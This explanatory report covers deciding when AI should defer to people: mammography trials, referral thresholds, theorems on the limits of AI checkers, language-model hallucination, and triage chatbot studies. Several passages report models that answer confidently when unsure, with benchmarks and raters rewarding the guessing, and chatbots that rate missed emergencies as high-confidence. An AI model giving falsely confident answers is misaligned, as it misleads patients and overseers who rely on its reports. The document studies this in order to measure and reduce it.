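The strongest clinical evidence on dividing cases between AI and people comes from breast screening. European programmes often have two radiologists read each mammogram, although more than 99% show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. Radiologists therefore spend most of their reading time on normal images.

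In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues counted 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. In a review of the trial in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reports that radiologists in the AI group also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0.

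The trial's main question was how many cancers the screening missed. Researchers estimate this from interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results after two years of follow-up.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
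|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI method if its interval-cancer rate was no more than 20% higher than the standard method's. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial (82 interval cancers with AI, 93 without), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial shows that using one reader instead of two for most examinations did not make screening much worse by this measure. The upper end of the confidence interval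 would still mean about 320 more interval cancers per million women than with the standard method.

The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the interval-cancer rate fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial cannot settle this because it did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

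### Scans that no radiologist reads

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. A Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), tested whether AI could clear low-risk examinations by itself. It included 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024, and applied two strategies to each woman's images. In one, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other, the AI classified low-risk examinations as normal and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Because every woman's images also had the standard reading, no woman had to rely on the AI alone.

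The AI strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 64% and raised the detection rate from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also recalled 15% more women for further tests, so it failed to meet the trial's requirement that recalls rise by no more than a set margin. The recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Among the women in the trial, that meant about 220 more recalls and about 30 more cancers detected. Both increases came from ordinary digital mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, detection and recalls stayed about the same while the workload fell by a similar amount.

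The detection rate is a net figure that includes the cancers radiologists found with the AI's help and leaves out any in the examinations the AI cleared. A hospital that wants to stop reading the cleared examinations needs a separate figure for the cancers among them, because Chow's rule applies to that error rate.

The costs also need more thought than in the X-ray example. A program that called every mammogram normal would be wrong less than 1% of the time, so with costs of 2 and 100, Chow's rule would let it clear everyone. Screening makes sense only if a missed cancer is much worse than those costs imply. If a missed cancer costs 5,000 times as much as a reading, the AI may clear a scan only when the chance of cancer is below 1 in 5,000. Testers would need at least 15,000 cleared scans without a cancer to support a claim that the AI meets this limit.

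Hospitals can also choose a middle course. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German programme in which the AI tags scans it considers normal but leaves a scan untagged if it has no confident prediction. Radiologists remain responsible for both tagged and untagged scans. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled several arrangements in which the AI replaced one of the two readers for some scans. One would have cut the workload by 44% but missed a cancer that double reading had found. Another would have cut it by 37% and missed none. One cancer is too few to show which arrangement is safer, but the example shows how a hospital can trade workload against risk by changing the threshold for relying on the AI and the cases it applies to.

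The work such a system saves depends on how many cases are easy. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* found that AI could identify half of the normal chest X-rays at an acceptable threshold. Because 29% of the X-rays were normal, radiologists would have about 15% fewer to report. In a clinic where 47% were normal, the same performance would leave them with about 23% fewer.

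### Workload and delay

Every referral takes up someone's time, and the delay can grow much faster than the number of referrals. Suppose a doctor can deal with 12 referred cases an hour, and the cases arrive at random. Under a standard model of queues, the average time from referral to answer is

1 / (12 − arrivals per hour) hours

Increasing referrals by 22%, from 9 to 11 an hour, triples the delay from 20 minutes to an hour. With 12 or more an hour, the queue keeps growing.

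Referrals can rise suddenly when conditions change. In the eye-scan study mentioned earlier, recalibrating a model on local cases raised the share of scans for which it did not give exactly one answer from 5% to 79%. A clinic that had planned to review only 5% of scans by hand might not have had enough staff to review 79%.

Delay also changes the threshold for referring a case. If a longer queue raises the harm of a referral from 2% to 6% of the harm of an error, Chow's rule allows the model to answer cases with up to a 6% chance of error. An overloaded hospital may therefore do less harm by accepting more of the AI's mistakes. It would be better to plan for this before the queue forms, for example by deciding which cases a doctor must always see.

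### When nobody can take over in time

Referring a case to a person can cause delay or harm while that person gets ready to act. A train that can stop may only arrive late. But if a driver needs five seconds to look up and take control of a car at 100 km/h, the car travels 139 metres in that time. A referral is therefore too late if the system detects its uncertainty only 50 metres from an obstacle.

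If a pilot needed three seconds to take over from a controller like the X8's, the aircraft would go without 150 commands. If it would crash without them, a referral is as harmful as the worst error, and the rule's threshold rises to 100%. The network should then issue its best guess, however uncertain it is.

Reporting uncertainty can therefore save such an aircraft only if it triggers an automatic backup. Likewise, a patient who depends on a ventilator for every breath needs a second machine or a nurse who can take over at once.

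### Could a system answer everything and never be wrong?

Mathematicians have proved that, for some kinds of question, no system can always answer correctly, however much computing power it has. Developers therefore can't make referral unnecessary by building a system that answers every question correctly.

Two of the mathematicians who compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code had earlier worked on this problem. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) begins with a question that looks easy. A patient needs a total dose of 1, in the shortest possible time, from two treatments that deliver *a*₁ and *a*₂ per second. How long should each treatment last? The patient should get only the faster one. With rates of 1/10 and 1/2, that means the second treatment for 2 seconds. If the rates are equal,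 any split of the dose takes the same time.

The difficulty is that a number can be described in many ways. One half can be "1/2", "0.5" or a computer program that prints as many digits as you ask for. A program that has printed 0.5000 so far might print zeros forever, or it might print a 1 in the billionth place. To reason consistently, in the paper's sense, an AI must give a correct answer whichever description it receives.

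A simplified version of the problem shows how the paradox arises. Let *a*₂ always be one half, and let *a*₁ be either one half or very slightly more or less. The problem is a tie only when *a*₁ is exactly one half, but infinitely many programs describe that case.

#### The five parts of the paradox

According to Part I, an AI can always be right if each problem is always worded the same way. In the simplified version, the developer stores an answer for the one sentence that describes the tie. For any other sentence, the AI calculates digits of the two rates until they differ, then picks the faster treatment. If someone describes the tie in a new way, this AI will calculate forever, but it will never give a wrong answer.

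According to Part II, an AI that accepts every wording and always answers will be wrong infinitely often. Anyone with its code can write a question that it will answer incorrectly. The question defines *a*₁ using a program that contains a copy of the AI. This program prints 0.5000… while it runs the copy on the same question. Once the copy answers, the program changes a later digit to make that answer wrong. For instance, if the AI picks the second treatment, *a*₁ is slightly larger than one half. The AI cannot avoid this by waiting, because it must eventually answer.

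Bastounis and colleagues calculate that such a question needs to be only about 3,300 characters longer than the AI's own code for arithmetic, if the programs are written in MATLAB. Another 12 characters allow a trillion different questions of this kind.

Part III concerns a second AI that checks the first. Even when the checker has a correct answer, it cannot always determine whether the first AI's answer is wrong. Suppose the checker has the correct answer "use only the first treatment", and the first AI has answered "use only the second". The first AI's answer is also correct if the rates are equal, but wrong if *a*₁ is slightly larger. The checker would have to establish whether the rates are exactly equal, which is harder than finding one correct answer. Even with random guessing, no checker can have a better than even chance of being right on every such question. If a randomised checker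 did beat even odds on every question in some collection, programmers could convert it into one that was always right on that collection.

According to part IV, an AI can give a correct answer that neither it nor any other AI can prove. For example, a stored answer to the tie may be correct even though no proof exists that the program describing *a*₁ will print zeros for ever.

Part V describes an AI that is never wrong and accepts every wording, but sometimes gives up. The user sets a time limit. In the simplified version, the AI calculates digits until the rates differ or the time runs out. If the rates differ, it gives the answer with a proof, and otherwise it replies "I don't know". With a long enough limit, it will solve every problem except the tie, on which it always gives up.

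#### The "I don't know" function

Any AI that is never wrong has what Bastounis and colleagues call an "I don't know" function. This function equals 1 for questions the AI will eventually answer and 0 for questions on which it will always give up.

For the dosage problems, no program can calculate this function. If one could, the AI could use it to identify immediately which questions to decline and would not need a time limit. A program can only approximate the function from below, starting at 0 for each question and changing permanently to 1 if it finds an answer. Mathematicians call such functions Σ₁. So when the AI gives up after ten minutes, nobody can tell in general whether an eleventh minute would have been enough.

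Since Turing's work in 1936, mathematicians have known that no program can decide for every other program whether it will eventually stop. So a system that always answers must get some of these questions wrong. The new result concerns problems that an AI can solve perfectly in one wording but not in every wording.

### A program that its checker cannot judge

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, ask how good a system can be if it is allowed to abstain. They define three properties:

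- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system is human-level if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all three. The proof uses a short program that refers to itself. Let A be a system that examines programs and reports whether they always stop, and consider this program G:

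```
program G:
    if A(G) = "always stops":
        repeat forever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

If A reports that G always stops, G runs forever and A is wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives this answer, so G takes the other branch and stops. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can follow this argument and conclude that G always stops, which means they can solve a problem that A cannot.

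Trust matters here because the argument starts from the assumption that A is accurate. Someone who doubted that could not complete the proof.

The short version assumes that A always finishes and does not act at random, but Panigrahy and Sharan give a longer program that works without these assumptions. They also prove similar results for planning, finding a route through a network, and checking whether a program ever does something harmful. Teaching A about G does not solve the problem, because the improved system would have its own version of G and the argument would apply again.

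Settling for calibrated probabilities doesn't remove the limit either. Suppose A always finishes and its stated probabilities must be within 25 percentage points of the truth. A still always abstains on some program that stops with at least 99% probability.

### What the theorems leave open

Both papers use very strict definitions. A system fails to be human-level if people can solve even one problem that it can't, even if it outperforms them on everything else. People also fail by a similar standard. For example, Alice cannot truthfully assert the sentence "Alice will never assert this sentence", though everyone else can see that it is true as long as she stays silent. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their results concern the worst case and do not claim that people reason better than machines in general.

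Developers of narrow systems can often avoid the problem by restricting the questions the system accepts. A hospital enters a dosage rate as a short decimal such as 0.5, not as a program, and any computer can check whether two short decimals are equal. Neither theorem prevents a developer from proving what a particular controller does in a particular region.

Restricting the questions is harder for an AI that checks software. Its developer could exclude programs that call the checker, but a program might contain a disguised copy of it. The checker therefore needs to be able to abstain, as does any general assistant that people expect never to be wrong.

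An answer can be wrong by the theorem's standard and still be harmless. If the two dosage rates are 0.5 and 0.500001, choosing the slower treatment makes the session 4 millionths of a second longer. Bastounis and colleagues count this as a wrong answer because the chosen durations are far from the best ones, but the patient would not notice. An engineer could instead require the total time to be within a millisecond of the shortest possible, and a program can always meet that requirement by calculating enough digits.

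The theorems also don't establish how often a system fails. A system that was wrong only on questions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would fail infinitely often, but only 6 times in the first million questions. A protective device at SIL 3 may fail on up to 1 demand in 1,000, so it doesn't have to be infallible, but its engineers need evidence about its failure rate in the conditions where it will work.

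Limits on computation don't explain most errors in medicine either. Some of the 82 interval cancers in MASAI's AI group may have been invisible on the mammogram or have started growing after it. No system could have found those cancers from the image, and a well-calibrated risk estimate would have given no particular reason to refer those cases.

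## Uncertainty in language models

Chow's rule requires an estimate of the chance that an answer is wrong, which a classifier can supply along with its label. Users of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, usually see only the text it produces. The model generates this text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by estimating how likely each token is to come next. It produces true and false sentences the same way, so a wrong answer can be as fluent and detailed as a right one.

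Language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Each reply looks fine by itself, but anyone who saw all three would know that at least two were wrong.

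### Three signals of doubt

The first signal of uncertainty is the model's own token probabilities. Suppose a patient asks how often to take a drug, and the model has written "Take one tablet every". If it gives "six" a probability of 60% and "eight" 35%, the timing is uncertain. But most tokens in an answer contain no medical facts, and their probabilities depend on the wording. If each token in a 50-token answer has a probability of 95%, the whole answer has a probability of only 8%. A correct answer can have such a low probability because the model could have worded the same advice in many other ways.

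Users of closed commercial models may not have access to these probabilities. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a workaround in which a separate open model scores the text. However, the score reflects the second model's uncertainty, and the two models may have learned different facts.

Anyone can look for signs of uncertainty in a chatbot by asking it the same question in several new conversations and checking whether the answers agree. The answers can differ because chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random.

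The easiest uncertainty signal to obtain is confidence stated in words, such as "90% sure" or "high confidence". The model generates this rating as it does the rest of its text, so the rating need not match the model's accuracy. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites older evidence that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But developers often train models further on human ratings, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters tend to prefer confident answers to hedged ones. An invented answer can therefore earn a better rating than "I don't know".

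### Semantic entropy

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a way to measure agreement, called semantic entropy, in *Nature*, in 2024. For the question about the drug, it works like this:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second model checks whether each answer implies the other, so "every six hours" and "at six-hour intervals" go in the same group.
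3. Work out each group's share. Suppose seven answers mean every six hours and three mean every eight hours. The shares are 0.7 and 0.3.
4. Multiply each share by its natural logarithm, add the results and reverse the sign:

−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61

The result would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten had different meanings. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which here is 0.27. A program that compared wording instead of meaning could give these ten answers the maximum score if no two were worded identically.

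The grouping can go wrong. Some versions convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and group answers with similar numbers, so "take 10 mg" and "take 100 mg" might end up in the same group.

Semantic entropy also can't show which group is right. It would still be 0.61 if the seven answers were wrong and the three were right. According to *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025), the method detects confabulation, where a model makes up an answer because it lacks the knowledge. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the entropy is zero. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", every answer was 2 or 3 instead of 1, so a majority vote would also have been wrong.

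Sampling ten answers also takes about ten times as much computing as sampling one, plus the computing needed to compare them. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reduces this computing by estimating semantic entropy from the network's internal values while it produces a single answer. But a hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet usually has no access to those values.

### Why training and grading reward guessing

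Developers first train a language model to imitate a huge collection of text, then adjust it in further training. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that the first stage causes hallucinations and that the usual grading methods keep the second stage from removing them.

A model can learn to avoid misspelt words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. If someone's birthday never appears in the training text, the model cannot tell the true date from the 364 false ones. The proof in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* treats the model as a fact-checker that accepts any statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability. If this checker misjudges 10% of a test set that is half true statements and half random false ones, the model will produce errors at least about 20% of the time, provided that there are far more possible false statements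 than true ones and that the model's probabilities roughly match the training text.

For facts without a pattern, the paper also gives a minimum error rate that anyone with the training text could estimate. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once provides an estimate of how many others are missing from the text.

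A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, and further training could teach a model to reply this way when it is unsure. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than zero. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

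Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions. One declines the remaining 40. The other guesses and gets 4 right, so it scores 64 points to the first model's 60. A developer who always keeps the higher-scoring version will end up with a model that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions for each question. If a model should answer only when its confidence is above *t*, a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a threshold of 75%, that is 3 points. A model with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

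*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. The cautious model in the example would still score 60, but the guesser would score 64 − (3 × 36) = −44.

The same team published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature* in May 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They call tests with stated penalties "open rubric" evaluations and want existing benchmarks to adopt them, because separate hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards.

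#### Would new scoring be enough?

Like Chow's rule, the proposal works only if the model's estimates of its own accuracy are reasonably well calibrated. New benchmarks also wouldn't change human raters' preferences, so training on their ratings could still reward overconfidence.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge some limits of their analysis. Their scoring treats all errors alike, so a date that is wrong by one day counts the same as a tenfold overdose. A long answer may also contain dozens of claims, only some of them false. Letting a model search the web reduces hallucinations, but under ordinary scoring, guessing still raises the expected score when the search finds nothing.

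*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on at least one possible input. A model can still learn to decline more of the questions it would get wrong.

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues left open whether existing models would adjust how often they abstain to match a stated penalty for errors. To test the whole proposal directly, researchers would train two copies of a model, one under each scoring rule, and compare their errors on new questions. Scores on benchmarks that penalise errors are only indirect evidence, because developers train their models in many different ways.

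### Factual accuracy of 2026 models

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis in October 2026, is a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining to answer doesn't change the score, so answering raises a model's expected score when its chance of being right is above 50%.

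Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right. The table's figures are rounded and calculated from the published scores. The last row applies the 3-point penalty, although both models might have declined more questions if tested under that rule.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
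| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly answered | 37% | 10% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Score if a wrong answer cost 3 points | 45 | 2 |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of these models, but when it gave a full answer, it was wrong about 24% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 4 Carbon is probably the better choice for a user who can't check the answers.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all its answers. A model that got 99 questions right and one wrong would therefore have a rate of 100%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, and Claude Fable 5.1's works out at about 69%. A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, since one that declined every question would score 0%. On an earlier version of the benchmark, described in Artificial Analysis'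 *AA-Omniscience*, the small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%.

Results from earlier in 2026 show that more capable models do not always abstain more. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5 had more knowledge than its competitors but gave wrong answers more often and abstained less often. In July, Claude Opus 5 led Artificial Analysis's general ranking, but its hallucination rate rose to 50% because it answered more often when unsure, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. These scores are not directly comparable with the October ones because the new version of the benchmark leaves out questions that had become too easy.

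Developers publish similar tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers an internal set of hard questions that the model answered without web search. The model got 60.1% right and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right.

These tests measure how often a model declines, but they don't ask it for a probability, so they can't show whether it is calibrated.

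### Missed emergencies

Medical triage, or deciding how urgently a patient needs care, is a harder test of these signals because people may act on the answer at once. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbots on 112 written psychiatric cases with four levels of urgency and asked for a confidence rating with each recommendation. In 23 of 415 answers about emergencies (5.5%), the chatbot recommended care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediate care, and it rated its confidence as high in all 23.

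The chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of 1,665 ratings, although only about 53% of their answers matched the intended level of urgency. Of the mistakes, 97% recommended care sooner than necessary. Some were debatable, because two clinicians who rated the same case agreed only 63% of the time. Still, a clinic that referred every answer with less than high confidence would have referred about 73 answers and caught none of the 23 missed emergencies.

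An earlier study found a much higher rate of missed emergencies. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's consumer health tool in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race to get 960 answers. In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (52%), the tool advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital at once. The prompt asked for a confidence score, but the article reports no results for it.

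That figure comes from only four cases, which covered asthma attacks and ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The tool missed no emergencies in a separate set of 128 answers about textbook emergencies such as stroke.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same cases to six other models in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. With the original prompt, which required one of four letters and did not allow clarifying questions, the models rated the urgency too low in 17% of answers on the four emergency cases. The rate was 50% when the researchers reworded the cases as patients might and let the models answer freely, and 21% when they kept the new wording but required a single letter.

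Much of this difference comes from converting advice into a letter that stands for a level of urgency. Many of the free-text answers told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to an emergency department if a test result was high or they couldn't do the test. The graders scored this as the second-highest level of urgency. A doctor who reviewed a sample thought that most of the advice was safe, and disagreed that the asthma patients had to go straight to an emergency department. The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots endanger patients. However, the replication does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the researchers could not test that product.

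Newer models missed fewer emergencies in a narrower field. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) submitted 50 cases three times to each of six models in August 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Of the 450 answers about emergencies, 6 did not advise going to hospital at once. Of all 900 answers, 89% gave the right level of urgency, but specialists judged that 28 (3.1%) contained a dangerous error, which could include unsafe instructions for self-treatment.

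Chatbots also rarely withhold a recommendation when they should. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, three models each gave 150 answers to questions about breathing problems. Only 11 of the 450 answers lacked an explicit recommendation, while 41 recommended too little urgency. That error occurred in 4.7% of answers from ChatGPT-5.5, 9.3% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% from Grok 4.1.

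Written cases are probably easier than real ones because someone has already selected and organised the relevant facts. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on the records of 39,375 emergency patients. According to Cai and colleagues, the best model was right about 62% of the time.

### Signals that could trigger a referral

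On this evidence, a referral rule can't rely on stated confidence. Recalibrating it wouldn't help, because the missed emergencies had the same "high" label as almost all the other answers.

Agreement among repeated answers is more promising. In the urology study, four combinations of model and emergency case produced at least one answer that failed to send the patient to hospital. The published rates imply that the model's three answers did not all agree in at least three of the four, so a rule that referred every disagreement would have caught those. The rule would have referred 4% to 22% of cases, depending on the model, which a clinic might be able to handle. Four examples are far too few to show how well it would work in practice.

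The same study also shows that such a rule would miss errors that a chatbot repeats. Ant Afu, a Chinese health chatbot, gave the same recommendation all three times in 48 of the 50 cases. At least 13 of its 150 answers were wrong, so it must have given the same wrong recommendation all three times in at least three cases. None of these was a missed emergency, because Ant Afu sent every emergency to hospital. A rule that compares only the level of urgency would also miss dangerous instructions in the rest of the answer.

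Token probabilities might work if the system has to choose one of a few levels, since the wording then matters much less. The developer would need to calibrate them on real cases in the format patients will use, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that the recommendation can depend on the format. In one of their tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised an asthma emergency in none of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer freely.

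Missing information is another useful signal. Fraile Navarro and colleagues estimated that 60% of the free answers made the advice depend on information the model had not been given, such as a blood sugar reading. A chatbot could ask for the reading and refer the patient if they can't provide it. This would not cover important facts that the model fails to identify as missing.

Developers can also trigger a referral automatically when a message suggests danger, but they need to test that trigger as carefully as the answers. ChatGPT Health can show a banner linking to a suicide crisis line, but in Ramaswamy and colleagues' tests it appeared for only 4 of 14 written cases about suicidal thoughts. For one patient who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only symptoms and history, and in none of 16 when the message also included normal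 laboratory results.

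## Disclosing limits, and how people respond

ChatGPT Health's crisis banner discloses a risk during use, but patients see it only if the system detects the danger. Other disclosures during use include confidence ratings and refusals. Developers can also publish a system's limits beforehand: its intended use, its operational domain, the people they tested it on, its error rates for different groups and its known failures. After release, they can report incidents and drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or equipment change.

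These disclosures suit different readers. A hospital's purchasing committee can study a long document, but a doctor with a patient has time for little more than a line on the screen. Incident and drift reports are for whoever decides whether the hospital should keep using the system.

### A specimen statement

Suppose a company sells ChestFlag, a fictional program that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays. Its leaflet might read:

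> ChestFlag uses advanced AI to detect collapsed lungs with 95% accuracy. Performance may vary. Clinicians should always use their own judgement.

All of this could be true, but it would not help a hospital decide whether to buy the program or when to distrust it. A usable statement would be longer:

> ChestFlag marks adult chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist reads them sooner. It must not be used for children or for patients with a chest drain, because we have not tested it on them. We tested it on 12,000 X-rays from four hospitals that supplied no training data. Of these, 600 showed a collapsed lung. ChestFlag missed 20 of the 500 taken on fixed scanners (4%) and 16 of the 100 taken on portable machines (16%). It also marked 570 of the 11,400 X-rays without a collapsed lung, so about half of its marks were wrong. It often misses small collapses at the top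 of the lung, and it can mistake a skin fold for a collapse. If an image is too dark, it shows "not assessed". The lack of a mark is never a reason to delay reading a portable X-ray. We ask hospitals to report missed cases to us. We send each hospital its own error figures every month and repeat the full test after every software update.

Both statements describe the same test. ChestFlag was right on 11,394 of the 12,000 images, which is 95%. But a program that never marked anything would have been right on 11,400.

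Even the longer statement has gaps. With only 100 collapsed lungs on portable images, the true miss rate on those images could be from 9% to 25%, and the company should give that range. The share of wrong marks also depends on how common the condition is. In a hospital where 1% of X-rays show a collapsed lung instead of 5%, about five in six marks would be wrong, even if ChestFlag worked just as well.

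### What European law will require

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or endanger people. The instructions must also explain how to interpret the output and how a person should oversee the system. Developers must give results for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", which leaves them some room to omit poor results.

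None of this applies yet. The obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the obligations and cites late technical standards as one reason. Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

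Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If ChestFlag went on sale in 2027 and its maker never redesigned it, Article 13 might never apply. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. EU medical-device law already requires instructions that cover a device's purpose, performance and remaining risks.

The rules for medical devices could still change. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving these devices to a different section of the Act's product list, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports. The Act's detailed requirements do not apply directly to products in that section, but lawmakers must take them into account when writing rules for those products. The Omnibus moved only machinery to that section. It also lets the Commission limit particular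 duties under the Act where product law already gives equal protection.

The Omnibus also weakened a duty to train users. The Act originally required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

### What the FDA requires, and what companies publish

The FDA already has binding labelling rules for some kinds of device. Under its regulation for triage software like ChestFlag, the label must describe the intended patients, compatible equipment and situations in which the software may fail. It must also break down test results by factors such as scanner type.

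In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance for AI-enabled devices. It recommended that labels explain the model's inputs and outputs, which data the developers used, how well the model works for different groups, and how the developers will monitor it. The draft included a sample model card, a short standard summary of a model. Companies do not have to follow FDA guidance, even in its final form.

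Disclosure can determine whether the FDA reviews a program. A 2016 law exempts certain programs that advise doctors if the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Programs that analyse medical images do not qualify. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on this exemption and became more lenient toward programs that give one recommendation instead of several options.

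Companies have published little about the devices the FDA has cleared. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, John Lin and colleagues examined the public summaries for 691 AI-enabled devices cleared up to July 2023. Of these summaries, 46.7% did not report the study design, 53.3% did not give the size of the training sample, and 95.5% contained no demographic information. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored 1,012 devices on 17 points of disclosure and found an average score of 3.3. Scores had risen by less than one point since the FDA and its partners published principles for good practice in 2021.

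Both audits used public summaries, so customers may receive more detail in the full labelling. But researchers and patients usually can't see that labelling, and hospitals can't easily compare products before contacting the sellers.

Incident reports are also scarce. Lin and colleagues found 489 reported adverse events, all from just 36 of the 691 devices. Most of the devices may be safe, or it may be that nobody reports an AI's mistake as a device failure when a doctor was supposed to catch it.

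### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, sold a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic developed the model using about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and told customers that the model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

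In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It caught 843 cases, but doctors had already given timely antibiotics in all but 183.

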